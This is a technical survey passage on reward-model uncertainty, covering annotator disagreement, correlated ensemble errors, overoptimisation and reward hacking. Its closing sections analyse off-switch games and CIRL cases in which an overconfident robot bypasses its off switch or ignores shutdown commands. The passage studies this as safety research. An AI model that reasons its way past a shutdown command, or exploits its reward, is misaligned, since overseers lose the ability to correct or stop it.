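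People's choices can also depend on things the learner can't observe, such as their goals or beliefs. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, proved an upper bound on the reward error when the learner has to estimate such a hidden state with an imperfect model. Part of the bound vanishes as comparisons accumulate, but the part that depends on the model's accuracy remains. A posterior that treats the estimated state as exact would still keep narrowing with more comparisons.

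Annotators are often inconsistent. In a study of personalised chatbot answers, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, but with so few repeats this difference could be due to chance.

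The Bradley-Terry formula predicts some inconsistency, so inconsistency alone is not evidence against it. If someone picks the better answer with probability p each time, two independent choices agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If we treat all pairs as alike and ignore ties, an agreement rate of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, which corresponds to an ordinary reward gap of 1.4.

Inconsistency is a problem when it skews ratings in one direction, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two datasets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random errors would largely have averaged out. The centre of a reward posterior therefore depends on whose answers the developers keep. The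 filtered data are not necessarily closer to what people want, since inconsistent annotators may also hold different values. Consistency checks also miss differences in how annotators interpret the question. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and one who takes it to mean supportive can both be perfectly consistent.

### One reward for everybody

When people disagree, a single reward has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who is answering. *Distributional Preference Learning* proves that if developers compare all pairs of answers equally often and the reward can take any form, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, which is also used as a voting rule, is its average probability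 of winning against each of the others.

Strong preferences therefore count for little, as with the minority in the earlier example. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an assistant for college applicants, most of them from wealthy families. The wealthy majority would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on comparisons teaches the assistant to leave them out, although the information matters a great deal to the poorer minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Hidden context therefore shifts the centre of the reward estimate, but the width, as before, becomes too small only if the same people answer repeatedly.

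They demonstrated the effect on HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested how often a reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots. A model trained only on harmlessness data did so for 3.7% of prompts, one trained only on helpfulness data for 52.4%, and one trained on both for 25.1%.

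Siththaranjan and colleagues propose predicting a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. One version, which wasn't told which labels came from which half of the data, attributed 47% of the variation in scores to hidden context in the combined data, against 11% and 23% in the separate halves. Scoring each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4% in the best version. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. But they stress that the spread measures disagreement, not uncertainty from limited data. Developers can use it to detect when a single reward is a poor summary, but it doesn't correct the width of a reward posterior.

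Other methods treat disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that each comparison has one true answer and estimates how reliable each annotator is. If annotators actually have different preferences, those in the minority will look unreliable and the method will give their answers less weight. This moves the centre of the estimate further towards the majority's preference and makes the estimate look more certain.

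Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, also keep one reward for everybody but let people differ in how closely they follow it:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(s(x) · [r(y) − r(y′)]).

The factor s(x) depends on traits x such as age, education and familiarity with language models. People with a large s choose reliably, and people with a negative s tend to pick the worse answer. The 60/40 population from the earlier example would fit this model perfectly if each person's group could be determined from the traits. With the majority as the reference group, the reward gap would be 2 and the minority would have s = −1. People who sincerely prefer blunt answers would therefore count as irrational or adversarial in the model.

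If people do share one reward, the method improves the width of the intervals. Both s and r have to be estimated from the same comparisons, which leaves less information about r. Liu and colleagues' formula subtracts the information used to estimate s, which widens the intervals. In simulations, their 95% intervals for the reward contained the true value between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time. The simulated data came from the assumed model, so these results test the formula but not the assumption that people share one reward.

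The real data came from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 annotators from 75 countries made 42,306 comparisons, about 28 each. The formula treats all of these as independent, so if one person's choices are correlated in ways the recorded traits don't explain, the intervals for individual rewards are probably too narrow. The interval for the difference between two answers' rewards is too wide, because it adds the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were unrelated. Both rewards use the same estimated weights, so when the answers have similar embeddings, most of the error cancels.

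## Why the members of a reward ensemble make the same mistakes

A wrong assumption about the annotators biases every reward model in an ensemble in the same way. Developers train several models in the hope that their mistakes will differ, so that disagreement between them warns of an error. In the earlier example of the tactful and the blunt answer, the fitted reward gap was 0.307, while the annotators' average gap was 0.4. Suppose the developers train five reward models, each on a different random resample of the 10,000 labels. The five fitted gaps will typically scatter around 0.307 with a spread of about 0.02, and all of them will miss 0.4 by roughly 0.09. The spread measures only how much the fit depends on which labels were sampled, so it does not reveal the error the models share.

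### What varies between members

Among ensembles that share one language model, those that need the least compute vary only the starting weights of the scoring layer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of ten such members, which together add 20,480 trainable parameters to a model with more than two billion. If the scoring layer is linear and the developers train it to convergence, the members end up nearly the same in directions that the comparisons cover, because the Bradley-Terry loss has a single lowest point there. In the remaining directions, they differ only by as much as their starting weights did.

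Resampling the comparisons for each member makes the members' disagreement also reflect the sampling error of a finite dataset. Fine-tuning the whole network from several seeds lets the members' internal representations diverge, though all of them start from the same pretrained model. Pretraining several language models from different seeds takes the most compute, but the members then start from different representations.

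The members of a reward ensemble share the same annotators, the pool of comparisons those annotators produced and the Bradley-Terry formula. Even separately pretrained members usually have the same architecture and learn from the same source of text. An error that comes from any of these can appear in every member.

### How much of the error the spread can show

Suppose that each member's score has an error with variance s², and that the errors of any two members have correlation c. When we subtract one member's score from another's, the shared part of the error cancels, so the difference has variance 2(1 − c)s². The squared spread is half the average squared difference over all pairs of members, and therefore

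expected squared spread = (1 − c)s².

The shared part does not cancel when the developers average the scores. The mean of K members has an error variance of

c·s² + (1 − c)s²/K.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives both results, using a slightly different definition of the spread. If c is 0.9, the spread reflects only 10% of the error variance. The table gives values for five members with s = 1.

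| Correlation c | Spread | Typical error of the mean | Error divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 3.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 10 |

Adding members does little about this. At c = 0.9, going from five members to 100 reduces the typical error of the mean from 0.96 to 0.95 and does not change the expected spread. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on an ensemble approaches the best achievable reward at a rate of 1/√K, but the proof requires unbiased members, and members fine-tuned from one base model may not be unbiased.

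A forecaster would call the ensemble with c = 0.5 sound. In a sound ensemble, the truth is like one more member drawn from the same distribution. Half the variance of each member's error then comes from the truth's distance from the centre, which all members share. The error of the ensemble's mean still exceeds the spread by 10% because there are only five members. So some correlation between members' errors is normal, and an ensemble becomes overconfident when c is well above 0.5.

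Uncertainty estimates that are sound on ordinary answers become overconfident on answers selected for high scores. Suppose a policy writes 64 equally good answers, the errors follow a bell curve with c = 0.5, and the developers keep the answer with the highest mean score. On average that answer is overrated by about 1.8, but the expected spread of its scores is still 0.71. Selecting for a high mean favours answers that the members overrate together, because their separate errors largely average out.

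Developers can't estimate c from the members' scores alone. Afrin and Shihab prove this with a substitution. If all members score an answer 2.0, the true reward may be 2.0 with no error, or 0.5 with a shared error of 1.5. Both cases produce the same scores, so any statistic calculated from them is also the same. Only outside evidence about quality can distinguish the two cases, and that evidence has its own errors. If developers use a stronger reward model as the standard, its mistakes look exactly like an error that all the members share.

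In Afrin and Shihab's audit of real models, four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.55 between their errors. But they measured those errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes may have raised the correlation.

### An early negative result

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested whether disagreement between ensemble members predicts error. Their reward models judged summaries of Reddit posts. Each member was a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer. They fine-tuned every copy in full and, for each member, gave each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 at random, so each learned from about half the data.

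To measure errors, the researchers needed the true probability that people would prefer one summary to another, which individual human labels do not provide. They therefore trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They sampled new labels from this oracle and trained ensembles on part of the relabelled data. For every pair of summaries, they could then compare the size of the ensemble's error with the variance of its members' predicted probabilities.

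Gleave and Irving found that the rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error, although the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, but they had no separately pretrained members to compare.

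A correlation of 0.36 is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it looks, because single errors vary by chance even when the spread is exactly right. A perfect ensemble with the same spread on every pair would have a correlation of zero. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the spread, so it can't establish overconfidence. Halving every member's distance from the mean would leave the ranking unchanged. But the test was lenient in one respect, because it didn't count mistakes that the ensemble shared with the oracle, which was itself a reward model.

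Gleave and Irving also used the members' disagreement to choose which summaries people should compare. From every 16 random pairs, the algorithm picked the pair the members disagreed on most. After 4,096 comparisons, the reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) reports the same result on Reddit summaries with far larger models. The ensemble members were small networks on top of one frozen language model with 7, 70 or 140 billion parameters, and choosing prompts by disagreement did not beat random choice at any size. It did help on news articles, which were unlike the training data. The paper attributes part of the failure to redundancy, since only about 70% of the prompts in a batch chosen by disagreement were distinct. Also favouring variety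 among the prompts reduced the number of labels needed by 31% to 33% compared with random choice. Because part of the failure to save labels came from how the algorithm used the spread, that failure is weak evidence against the spread itself.

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) compared three separately fine-tuned reward models with a single network that had three scoring layers. In each case they trained policies on the lowest of the three scores, and a larger reward model gave both sets of policies similar ratings. Fine-tuning three full copies apparently added little useful variety, which indirectly supports the suspicion that ensemble members are too similar.

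### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining directly. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news without factual errors.

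The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data similar to the training data. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The differences appeared when the team used the models to select outputs. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers and developers keep the one with the highest reward score. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the selected answers significantly lower scores than the selecting model did. Models from the same pretraining run gave scores closer to the selecting model's, so they overrated the answers too. On Reddit summaries and assistant answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different answers from the same 16 more than half the time. Training a policy on one of the models also reduced the agreement between them.

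Averaging helped, as the disagreement after selection had suggested it would. Eisenstein and colleagues built pretrain ensembles, whose five members came from different pretraining runs, and fine-tune ensembles, whose five members shared one pretraining run. They measured how often the selected Reddit summary beat an ordinary output of the same language model.

| Reward used for selection | Win rate | Losses |
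|---|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% | 14.7% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90% | 10% |

Using different pretraining seeds thus removed about a third of a single model's losses, and using different fine-tuning seeds removed about a seventh. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons decided the wins, so its errors may have inflated the results of all three. The team therefore also used a separate language model as a judge. Its verdicts confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles on Reddit summaries, but on assistant answers they showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble in best-of-n selection.

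Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n selection does. During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's score sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most with single models, less but still often with fine-tune ensembles, and least with pretrain ensembles.

### Failures that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that the pretrain ensemble had failed to prevent. They found five, and report that all members rated these changes as improvements.

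On the assistant task, policies began to write their answers as lists. In the human data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, so the format alone did not predict what people chose. After training, roughly 50% of answers were lists for the ensemble and for three of its five members.

Reddit summaries became about twice as long with the ensemble, and the longest string of characters they shared with the original post also doubled. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training amplified both far beyond anything in the data.

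With every member of the ensemble, news summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. The reward on this task measured only whether the source supported the summary, and a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to include an unsupported one. Ensembles improved results only a little here, and using members from different pretraining runs made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that such a narrow objective led all the models to the same simple strategy.

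Subtracting the spread of the members' scores from the ensemble's score would not have stopped changes like these, because the spread is close to zero where the members agree.

### Why members extrapolate alike

An invented example shows how ensemble members can agree far from the data and still be badly wrong. Suppose a reward model scores answers only by how thorough they look, and all the answers people compared lie between 0 and 1 on this scale. Within that range, the true reward rises from 0 to 2 because people like thoroughness. Beyond 1, the extra material is padding, and the true reward stays at 2. Five members that each fit a linear reward to the comparisons get slopes of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1.

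At a thoroughness of 1, the mean score is 2.0, which is exactly right, and the spread is 0.07. Training then pushes the policy to a thoroughness of 5, where the mean score is 10 and the spread is 0.35. The spread has grown fivefold, but the error has grown from 0 to 8, about 23 times the spread. The members are all straight lines with different slopes, so their spread doesn't reflect the possibility that the true relationship is curved.

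If the developers measure disagreement in predicted probabilities, as Gleave and Irving did, they will see even less. In a comparison with an answer of thoroughness 0, all five members give the padded answer a probability above 99.99%. The logistic function almost erases the differences between their scores.

Real reward models are more complex than straight lines, but they have the same problem where no comparisons correct them. Their behaviour there depends on the architecture, the pretrained representation and the trend in the nearest data, all of which the members may share. Eisenstein and colleagues offer a similar explanation, citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data, where reinforcement learning can take a policy. They add that dropout may fail in the same way.

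*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensemble members with independent random starts converged to very similar predictions, and kept agreeing on shifted data where their errors grew. But graph neural networks smooth information across linked data points, which limits disagreement in a way that may not apply to reward models.

### Whether the finding holds for larger models

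Repeating the experiment with five pretraining seeds on models of current size would be very expensive, and nobody seems to have done it. Studies from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless support its main findings. They found that reward models inherit errors from their base models, and that even models from different developers share some errors.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two base models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings. They then scored every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models favoured words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love". The gap narrowed during training but remained after about 77,000 comparisons,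 and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 or more. Even then, a gap remained between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and those based on Llama and Gemma.

Five copies of one base model would share such a leaning, so the spread of their scores would give little sign of it. Using larger models is unlikely to help, because the difference between the underlying Llama and Gemma models grew with size, up to 70 billion parameters. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests one reason why larger members might agree more. When several ensembles each average many models, the disagreement between the ensembles vanishes as each one grows. A large network may behave somewhat like such an average, so large networks may agree with each other even when they are wrong.

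Combining different base models in an ensemble exposes some errors but not others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five reward models, most of them near the state of the art. An older model favoured wordy answers while several newer ones penalised them, so an ensemble of these models would show disagreement about length. But all five preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with an expression of doubt. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the hedged one. The ensemble would share this bias against hedging, with little spread in its scores to reveal it.

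Language models that are prompted to judge answers, without training on comparisons, also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families choose the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, which made nine votes worth about two independent ones. On a separate task, judging how one sentence relates to another, 9.1% of the models' unanimous verdicts disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models' errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. The three most strongly correlated pairs of judges on that task each combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, but also between models that are individually more accurate, so choosing more accurate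 members may not make an ensemble's errors more varied.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy trained to solve maths problems, where the reward was the average verdict of four language models from different families on whether the solution was correct. Accuracy improved at first and then fell while the average reward kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that most evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong. In a separate run with a single evaluator, the researchers included the correct answer in 1% of the evaluation prompts, and accuracy declined only slightly.

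## What overconfidence does to training, questioning and deference

A spread that is too small undermines three uses of reward uncertainty. Developers can use reward uncertainty to keep a policy away from outputs that the reward model may be overrating, and to decide which comparisons to pay for next. Some researchers also hope that an AI system will accept correction from people if it is uncertain about the reward.

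### Selecting for overestimates

Suppose a language model writes 64 answers to one prompt. Their true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores each answer at its quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 1. The errors roughly cancel across all 64 answers, but the highest-scoring answer will typically score 3.3 above average, and half of that, about 1.7, is error. With 10,000 answers, the highest-scoring answer typically scores 5.4 above average, and half of that is again error.

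Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. If quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, an answer's expected quality above average is its score above average multiplied by

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

Developers who know the size of the error can correct for selection by halving the 3.3, which gives an expected quality of 1.7. If they believe the typical error is a third of its real size, they multiply by 0.9 instead and expect a quality of 3.0.

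Understating the error also invalidates a guarantee proved by Afrin and Shihab. If large errors are no more common than under a bell curve, the best of K answers is overrated by at most √(2v·log K) on average, where v is the error variance. The bound is 2.9 in this example. With the understated error it would be 0.96, less than the overrating that actually occurs.

### Overoptimisation

Measuring this effect with human judges would have taken a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised policies against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the outputs with the gold model.

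The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Training past the peak is called overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed

d·(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection,

d·(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

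Independent errors like those in the first example can't explain the fall, because quality would still rise with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping, as with the padded answers in the earlier example. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they warn that this may depend on the settings.

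Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They analysed a simplified model in which the qualities of answers are independent draws from a bell curve. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K is well above log M, further optimisation can therefore gain little and risks overoptimisation. Experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion fitted the predicted dependence on M well, though for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well as √log M. More data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range tested, raises √log M by only 40%.

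### Subtracting the uncertainty

When errors are larger for some answers than for others, selecting the highest score favours answers with large errors. An obvious remedy is to lower the scores of uncertain answers. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with ensembles of five reward models, which they combined in three ways:

- the mean of the members' scores
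- the score of the worst member, meaning the lowest of the five
- the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance of the scores.

Their setup followed Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The ensemble members shared a pretrained model and all the training data, but differed in the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In half the experiments, the researchers randomly reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

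In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules beat a single reward model. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and 75% higher with noisy ones. The worst-member rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance.

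The members' disagreement was evidently informative here. With noisy labels, the variance among members grew about 2.5-fold when a policy trained on their mean, but only by about 20% when the variance penalty was added. However, the setup favoured ensembles in one respect. The labels came from one consistent reward plus random noise, so the members could not share a wrong assumption about the annotators.

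### Where the penalty comes from

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from a single formula. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for an answer. An imaginary opponent replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q, but pays β for every unit of KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest value the opponent can achieve for

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

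To find it, let Z be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p·e^(−r/β)/Z, which gives more weight to low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of the KL divergence shows that the opponent's total equals

−β·log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*).

The second term is zero if Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the minimum is

−β·log E[e^(−r/β)].

For a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the expectation is e^(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and the pessimistic reward becomes

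m − s²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The general formula approaches the mean as β grows and the worst member as β shrinks to zero. Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two could differ.

The bell-curve version can be too harsh. For the ensemble in the first section, with scores of 2.1, 1.9, 2.4, 1.6 and 2.0, and β = 0.1, the general formula gives 1.75, while the bell-curve version gives 1.58, which is lower than any member's score. Pessimism is a deliberate precaution against reward models that policies can exploit; uncertainty alone does not imply a penalty. A second derivation by Hahami and colleagues averages over the possible rewards without an opponent and gives m + s²/(2β), which favours uncertain answers.

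The penalty depends on the square of the spread, so a spread three times too small makes the penalty nine times too small. In the earlier table, the ensemble whose members' errors had a correlation of 0.9 was overconfident by this factor of three. Suppose β = 1 and two answers are equally likely at the start. A familiar answer has a mean score of 2 and a real uncertainty of 0.3, and an unusual one has a mean of 3 and a real uncertainty of 1.5. Their pessimistic rewards are 1.96 and 1.88, so the policy slightly favours the familiar answer. If the ensemble's spreads are 0.1 and 0.5 instead, the rewards are 2.00 and 2.88, and the policy favours the unusual answer by 2.4 to 1. Without any penalty, the ratio would be 2.7 to 1.

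The penalty also does little to correct the five reward models that scored answers by how thorough they looked. With β = 0.1, the penalised score at a thoroughness of t is 2t − 0.025t². It keeps rising until t = 40, although extra thoroughness stops helping at t = 1. Tripling the spread would move the peak to t = 4.4.

Developers can compensate with a larger λ, and Hahami and colleagues suspect that the values researchers choose by trial already make up for some of the miscalibration. But because the same λ applies to every answer, it can't correct a spread that is about right for ordinary answers and far too small for answers that all the members score too highly.

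### Penalties that delay the failure

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), Sun, Cheng and colleagues trained a reward model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. They measured an answer's uncertainty by how much its reward distribution overlapped with those of other answers, and subtracted a multiple of this uncertainty from the reward as a penalty. To judge the policy, they used another reward model trained on a separate half of the data. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's quality began to fall after about 1,500 training steps. With the penalty, quality reached a higher peak and began to fall after about 3,000 steps. An ensemble of five models delayed the fall only slightly. When they made the penalty ten times larger, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

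Sun and colleagues also reversed a growing share of the training labels. The estimated uncertainty rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell again, so a model trained mostly on reversed labels became confident of the wrong preferences. They consider this the correct behaviour, and it is correct for a measure of how consistent the labels are. But a penalty based on such a measure gives no protection when annotators consistently make the same mistake.

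The assumptions behind other penalties are also optimistic. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* illustrates its method with a choice among three options, simulated 1,000 times with random errors in the scores. A policy that ignored the size of the errors did worse than choosing at random in 39% of runs, compared with 0.15% for one that allowed for it. The simulated errors were independent and unbiased, and the method used their true variances. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking in small grid worlds, where reward hacking means that an agent exploits flaws in its reward. The method assumes that the expected error of the reward is bounded by an increasing function of the measured uncertainty. This assumption fails when all ensemble members make the same large error and so barely disagree.

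Penalising each answer separately can also be needlessly pessimistic. It assumes the worst for every answer at once, although there may be no single reward function that scores them all so low. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) therefore optimises against the worst single reward function within a confidence region calculated from the reward model's embeddings. On two public datasets, it reports better policies than with separate penalties. The protection depends on the region containing the true reward, and a region that has shrunk around a pseudo-true reward may not contain it.

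### Questions the learner does not ask

Developers may use active learning, as Gleave and Irving did, and let an algorithm choose which comparisons to collect. The algorithm usually chooses those with the largest estimated uncertainty. If the reward model is wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low, the algorithm does not collect the answers that would correct the mistake.

In the thoroughness example, suppose the algorithm can ask people to compare answers with a thoroughness of 0 and 0.5, or of 1 and 5. For the first pair, the five members' predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around 73%, which is correct. For the second, they all predict that about 99.97% of people will prefer the padded answer, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points. The correct figure is 50%, because the padding adds nothing. The algorithm picks the first pair because disagreement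 there is about 70 times greater, and it learns almost nothing new. Even a few answers about the second pair would have been strong evidence that all five members were wrong.

A Bayesian linear head can make the same mistake. Suppose the compared answers in the earlier example, with uncertainties of 0.1 and 1 after 99 comparisons, differed in accuracy instead of length, and no annotator checked the facts. An algorithm that always selects questions about the more uncertain feature will select 99 about politeness before it returns to accuracy. If the developers give annotators a fact-checking tool in the meantime, the annotators will have no accuracy questions to use it on until those 99 are finished.

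Overconfidence may have contributed to the active learning failures reported by Gleave and Irving and by Melo and colleagues, but neither experiment isolated it from other causes, such as redundant questions. A simple precaution is to choose some comparisons at random, because a random choice doesn't depend on the spread.

Another option is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues' formula gives an estimate of the benefit. If the constants a and b stay the same in every round, splitting the training into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold score by b·d·log k. This gain comes from shrinking the term that makes the gold score fall, but the part of the loss that they attribute to independent errors remains.

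### The off-switch game

Some proposals for keeping AI systems under human control also use reward uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is considering an action worth U to a human. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

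A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), and the robot gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

compared with the better of its other two options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision carries information about U. The more certain the robot is, the less this information is worth, and Δ falls to zero as the spread of its belief does.

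It falls much faster than the spread. In the table, the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with a mean of 1. The last column adds a human who makes the wrong decision at a fixed rate, whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic human who errs mostly when little is at stake, but the dependence on the spread is similar.

| Spread of the robot's belief | Gain from waiting for a faultless human | Highest human error rate at which the robot still waits |
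|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 7.1% |
| 1/2 | 0.0042 | 0.42% |
| 1/3 | 0.00013 | 0.013% |

If a robot's reported uncertainty is a third of what it should be, the robot underestimates the gain from waiting for the human by a factor of about 650. When the human errs in 1% of decisions and the robot's uncertainty should be 1, the robot should wait. If it instead reports an uncertainty of 1/3, it calculates that the human's mistakes would do more harm than the human's knowledge would do good, so it bypasses the switch. A completely certain robot would wait only if the human never erred.

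### Deference under a wrong model

A robot that stops deferring once it has learned the reward may be right to do so. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that blind obedience is a poor goal, because people give mistaken orders and a robot with a perfect model of their preferences can always do better by ignoring those mistakes. They also find that a robot whose model lacks features people care about is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient.

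For example, someone might tell a delivery robot to take a longer route because the short one passes a sleeping child. If the robot's model has features for time and energy but none for noise, no setting of its weights makes the longer route score higher, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and takes the short route.

Milli and colleagues suggest erring towards models with too many features, and propose a test for missing ones. A robot that estimates its reward from the orders it has received should nearly always obey the first order, because it has no earlier evidence against it. If the robot's estimate would lead it to disobey that order, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should become more obedient.

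Carey (2017) is more pessimistic in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent learns the reward by interacting with a human who knows it. Carey constructs scenarios in which errors a programmer might make in the set of candidate rewards remove the agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

For example, suppose an action is really worth −5, but the robot considers only the values +1 and +3, which it thinks equally likely, and assumes that the human is noisily rational. The human presses the switch. Such a human would press it by mistake 27% of the time if the value were +1 and 5% if it were +3, so the robot now gives +1 a probability of 85%. It has treated the command as evidence, as the theory requires, and still expects the action to be worth 1.3. The estimate can't fall below 1, however often the human presses the switch.

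*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the dispute over whether ignoring some shutdown commands is a feature, as Milli and colleagues hold, or a bug, as Carey holds. The answer depends largely on whether the robot's model is right, and an overconfident posterior is a poor guide to that. Carey concludes that obedience to shutdown commands should depend on weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on a correct prior and a correct set of candidate rewards.

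*Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent, which learns its reward from people, shuts down when it should under four conditions. The agent must know the hidden variable behind the human's judgement, know everything the human has observed, and be able to control the shutdown, and the human must never request a shutdown without need. An agent that is certain of the wrong reward fails the first condition but calculates that it has met it.

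Correct uncertainty about the reward is not always enough either. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the AI system each see only part of the situation, so the system may have reason to disable its off switch because it has information the human lacks.

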